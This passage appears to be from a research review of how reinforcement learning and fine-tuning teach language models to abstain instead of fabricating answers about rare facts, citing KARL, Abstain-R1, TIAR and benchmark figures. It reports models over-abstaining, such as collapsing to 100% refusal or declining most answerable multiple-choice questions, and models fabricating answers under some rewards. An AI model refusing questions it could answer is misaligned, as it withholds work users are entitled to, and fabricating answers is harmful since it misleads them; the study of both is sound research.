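A model might abstain when the name in the question is unfamiliar. That would work for a poet whom no training document mentions, and would explain Jung and Gonen's finding that models' abstention rates on invented names tracked those on rare real ones. It would work less well for half-familiar names and would fail for the musician Abe Lincoln, whose name looks familiar because of the president.

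A model that decided whether to answer only by recognizing Dante's name would answer a question about his wife, whom few documents name, as readily as one about his birthplace. Abstention is therefore likely to carry over better to obscure people than to obscure facts about well-known people.

Reward models can also hallucinate about unfamiliar subjects. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* finds that this can seriously weaken reinforcement learning meant to make long answers more factual, and that controlling how the reward model errs reduces the damage. The paper reports better results on biographies and on plots of books and films. One way to control the errors would be to train the reward model to give low scores to claims it cannot judge. A fabrication about an obscure poet would then lower the language model's reward even if the reward model could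 not tell that it was false.

### Training on one set of questions and testing on others

*KARL* tested how far abstention generalizes by training instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The models generated eight responses to each question, and the reward depended on whether any of them was right.

| Group of eight rollouts | Reward for a right answer | Reward for abstaining | Reward for a wrong answer |
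|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None right | – | +1 | −1 |

Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only when the model seems unable to answer. The researchers then tested the models on other questions from Natural Questions and on three sets that were not in the training data: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions), and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives Llama's results before and after training, with g calculated from the published percentages. Even before training, the prompt included an instruction to abstain when uncertain.

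| Test set | k, before / after (%) | g, before / after (%) | Fabrications per 100 questions, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 42.7 | 90 / 29 | 55.3 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 67.9 | 95 / 27 | 27.1 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 / 57.7 | 99 / 22 | 43.9 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 80.0 | 98 / 55 | 18.0 / 10.9 |

Llama's guess rate fell at least as far on TriviaQA and BioASQ as on Natural Questions, so the model had not simply memorised which questions to decline. The effect was weaker on multiple-choice questions, especially for Qwen, whose guess rate fell only from 92% to 82% on ARC-Challenge. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, Qwen's guess rate fell from over 60% to under 40%.

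However, all three new sets were easier for both models than the one they were trained on. Before training, Llama answered 39% of Natural Questions correctly and at least 56% of each new set. For rare facts, abstention has to carry over in the other direction, from easier questions to harder ones. The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because their training reduced guessing even on SimpleQA, where their Qwen3 model could answer hardly any questions.

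Training a model to abstain can reduce guessing on one set of questions and increase it on another. *KARL* compares its method with RLKF, an earlier method that uses preference training to teach a model when to decline. After RLKF training on Natural Questions, Qwen's guess rate on that set fell from 58% to 42%, but it rose from 66% to 97% on TriviaQA and from 62% to 89% on BioASQ. Testing only on questions like those in training would have missed these increases. With Llama, RLKF lowered the guess rate on all three sets. The researchers ran the rival methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own, but the increases with Qwen are large enough to take seriously.

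### Why the training questions must include some the model cannot answer

The difficulty of the training questions also matters. In another experiment, *KARL* compared Llama's usual training with training on only easy or only hard questions. Llama originally answered the easy questions correctly about 90% of the time and the hard ones about 10% of the time. *KARL* tested all three versions on the same questions from Natural Questions.

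| Training questions | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | g (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 29 |
| Hard | 43.0 | 38.6 | 18.4 | 32 |
| Easy | 48.5 | 0.5 | 51.0 | 99 |

After training on easy questions, the model guessed even more often than its starting rate of 90%, because the reward had taught it to answer every time. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, the probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, so training almost never rewards abstaining and nearly always penalises it. The model kept this habit on harder questions.

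Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a post-training mix that covers only well-known facts. But it is an extreme case, because the model could answer almost all of the training questions. It does not show how many hard questions a developer would have to add, and if the earlier calculation with u is right, the number could be small.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, found a similar effect with questions that nobody could answer, such as a mathematics problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On their main test, the model declined to answer 68% of unanswerable questions, compared with only 4% for a version trained without such questions.

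With those questions included, abstention carried over to two benchmarks not used in training. The model declined 40% of unanswerable questions on Abstain-QA, up from 30%, and 91% on SelfAware, up from 82%. It declined only slightly more of the answerable questions on Abstain-QA, 16.8% compared with 15.3%.

Recognising an unanswerable question is different from recognising a gap in one's knowledge, though. A careful reader can see that y is missing from the problem, but can't tell from a question about an obscure poet's birthplace whether a particular model has learned the answer.

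The reward in Liang and colleagues' experiment could even encourage guessing about the poet. For answerable questions, it gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The poet's birthplace is an answerable question, so a model that doesn't know it would score higher by inventing a town than by admitting this. A model trained this way could get better at spotting unanswerable questions but become less likely to abstain when it doesn't know a rare fact.

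Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, avoided that problem by using 656 training questions that all had answers, many of them beyond the model. They started with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Once the training procedure had calculated each rollout's advantage, they added

1 − 2p

to the advantage of every abstaining rollout, where p is the share of right answers among the rollouts that attempted one. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, p is 0 and the advantage of abstaining rises from +1.73 to +2.73. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, p is 6/7 and the advantage of abstaining falls from −0.90 to −1.61. The advantages of right and wrong answers stay the same.

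This seems a sensible way to discourage needless abstention, but the evidence that it works better is weak. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers cases such as false premises, outdated information and matters of opinion. On a measure that balances missed abstentions against needless ones, their method beat the same training without the adjustment on just 17 of 31 datasets, and they trained each version only once.

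The results also changed erratically with the size of the adjustment. On FreshQA, which tests changing facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with 0.3 times the adjustment and 56% with 0.5 times. This suggests a single run can be misleading. The main comparison includes only trained models, so it does not show how much abstention those 656 questions produced.

### When abstention spreads too far

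A model can also learn to abstain too much, and can stop answering altogether when the reward is fixed at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which always reinforces abstaining. In one test in *KARL* that updated the model after every 64 questions, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. It could not recover, because a group in which every rollout abstains has no effect on training.

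The researchers avoided this by training in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions used a right-or-wrong reward, so groups without a right answer could not push the model towards abstaining. The other half used the reward in the earlier table, which preserved some abstention. The second stage used that reward for every question.

When the researchers used the right-or-wrong reward for every question in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and the second stage did not restore the behaviour, so the model still had to abstain sometimes after the first stage. This agrees with Clay and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response the model hardly ever produces.

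Fine-tuning can make a model abstain even more indiscriminately. *KARL* also tested R-Tuning, an older method that changes the training answer to "I don't know" when a model seems unsure. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, Llama declined to answer 88% of the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge. Its wrong answers fell from 18.0 to 1.9 per 100 questions, but its right answers fell from 81.7 to 10.3, so it lost more than four right answers for each wrong one it avoided. The training contained no multiple-choice questions, so the model may have treated the format as unfamiliar.

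A penalty for needless abstention helps. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, their model declined 36% of answerable questions, up from 20%, and answered 46% correctly, down from 57%.

By comparison, Llama's accuracy held up well after the full *KARL* training, staying within four points of the original model's on every test set. But comparing it with the original understates the accuracy lost by learning to abstain. A version trained on the same questions with only the right-or-wrong reward answered 56.3% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the version that learned to abstain. On BioASQ, the figures were 66.0% and 57.7%. Some of the extra right answers must be lucky guesses, but others are probably facts that the more cautious version could have given.

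Models are especially likely to over-abstain on rare facts, because they recall them less reliably. Suppose a model names an obscure poet's birthplace correctly in 20% of its attempts. The probability that it fails in all eight attempts is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and training then rewards it for abstaining. With four attempts, the probability is 41%. When the researchers reduced the number of attempts from eight to four, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and its abstention rate rose from 41% to 57%. Raising the number to 16 brought no further benefit.

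They also trained the models on these factual questions without letting them reason first. This may have taught the models to decline some questions they could have answered after reasoning, especially questions about rare facts.

None of these three studies separates rare subjects from popular ones in its main results, and an average can hide what happens to the rare ones. Let s be the share of rare questions among all those a model does not answer correctly. Then

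overall g = s × (g on rare questions) + (1 − s) × (g on other questions).

If s, the share of questions about rare subjects, is 20%, a model that guesses on 90% of those questions and 10% of the others guesses on 26% overall. That is slightly lower than Llama's 29% on Natural Questions, which mostly covers popular subjects. So the published average would be possible even if training had hardly changed how often the model guessed about rare subjects.

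### Frontier models that know more and guess less

Some larger commercial models now combine wide knowledge with very little guessing. This was uncommon when AA-Omniscience appeared in 2025. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low guess rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) gives its guess rate as 86%. It therefore fabricated answers to about 37% of all questions. The lowest guess rate Artificial Analysis listed at the time was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

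The company has since replaced the test with a harder version that leaves out questions most models had mastered. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and most models score lower on it, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, which is k, the hallucination rate, which is g, and a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions.

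The results page lists only the top three models on each measure, but most of the missing figures follow from the formulas. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 22 of every 32 questions it did not get right, which makes g about 69%.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a net score of 54 and a guess rate of 11%. With the net score written as a fraction, k − (1 − k) × g = 0.54, so

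k = (0.54 + 0.11) / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 59%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Its net score was therefore no higher than 46, so it answered at most about 48% correctly.

| Model | k (%) | g (%) | Fabrications per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 69 | about 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | 11 | about 5 | 54 |
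| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 | 4 | 2–4 | at most 46 |

Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable, and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. A model can have a low guess rate and still answer most of a hard test correctly. Argon guessed even less than Carbon but was right on at least ten fewer questions in every 100. It may know less, or it may decline more questions that it could have answered.

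Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but Argon has a lower guess rate and fewer fabrications per question.

These low rates probably do not come from memorising the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones, and the two scores correlated at 0.991. If Carbon and Argon follow the same pattern, their low rates also hold on questions their developers could not have trained them on.

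That is evidence that abstention carries over, but perhaps only to questions of the same kind. The test consists of questions with short, exact answers on subjects such as law, health and software. Developers can write similar questions for training, and they have a reason to, because the guess rate now counts for part of the company's main ranking. In the test's original version, the prompt also included an instruction to answer only if confident, and models may guess more without it.

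How Google achieved these rates is also unclear. Tom's Hardware reports the company's claims that Carbon reduces unsupported statements by twice as much as Argon and will leave an action undone rather than fabricate a result. The article does not describe the training, so the rates could reflect broader training on rare facts, caution learned from other questions, or both.

The test also does not measure how often a question's subject appears in text. Jackson and colleagues describe choosing the original questions for difficulty and sorting them by topic, such as law or health. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Coke is a common fuel, but the figure may appear mainly in technical tables. A question can also be too specialised for anyone but an expert to answer, even though many textbooks contain the answer.

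The overall guess rate, g, still limits how often a model can guess about rare facts. The guess rate on those facts is highest if every wrong answer concerns one of them, and it then equals g/s, where s is again the share of rare facts among the questions the model did not answer correctly. If s were 20%, Argon could guess on at most 20% of the rare questions it did not answer correctly, and Carbon on at most 55%. If s were 4%, Argon could guess on all of them.
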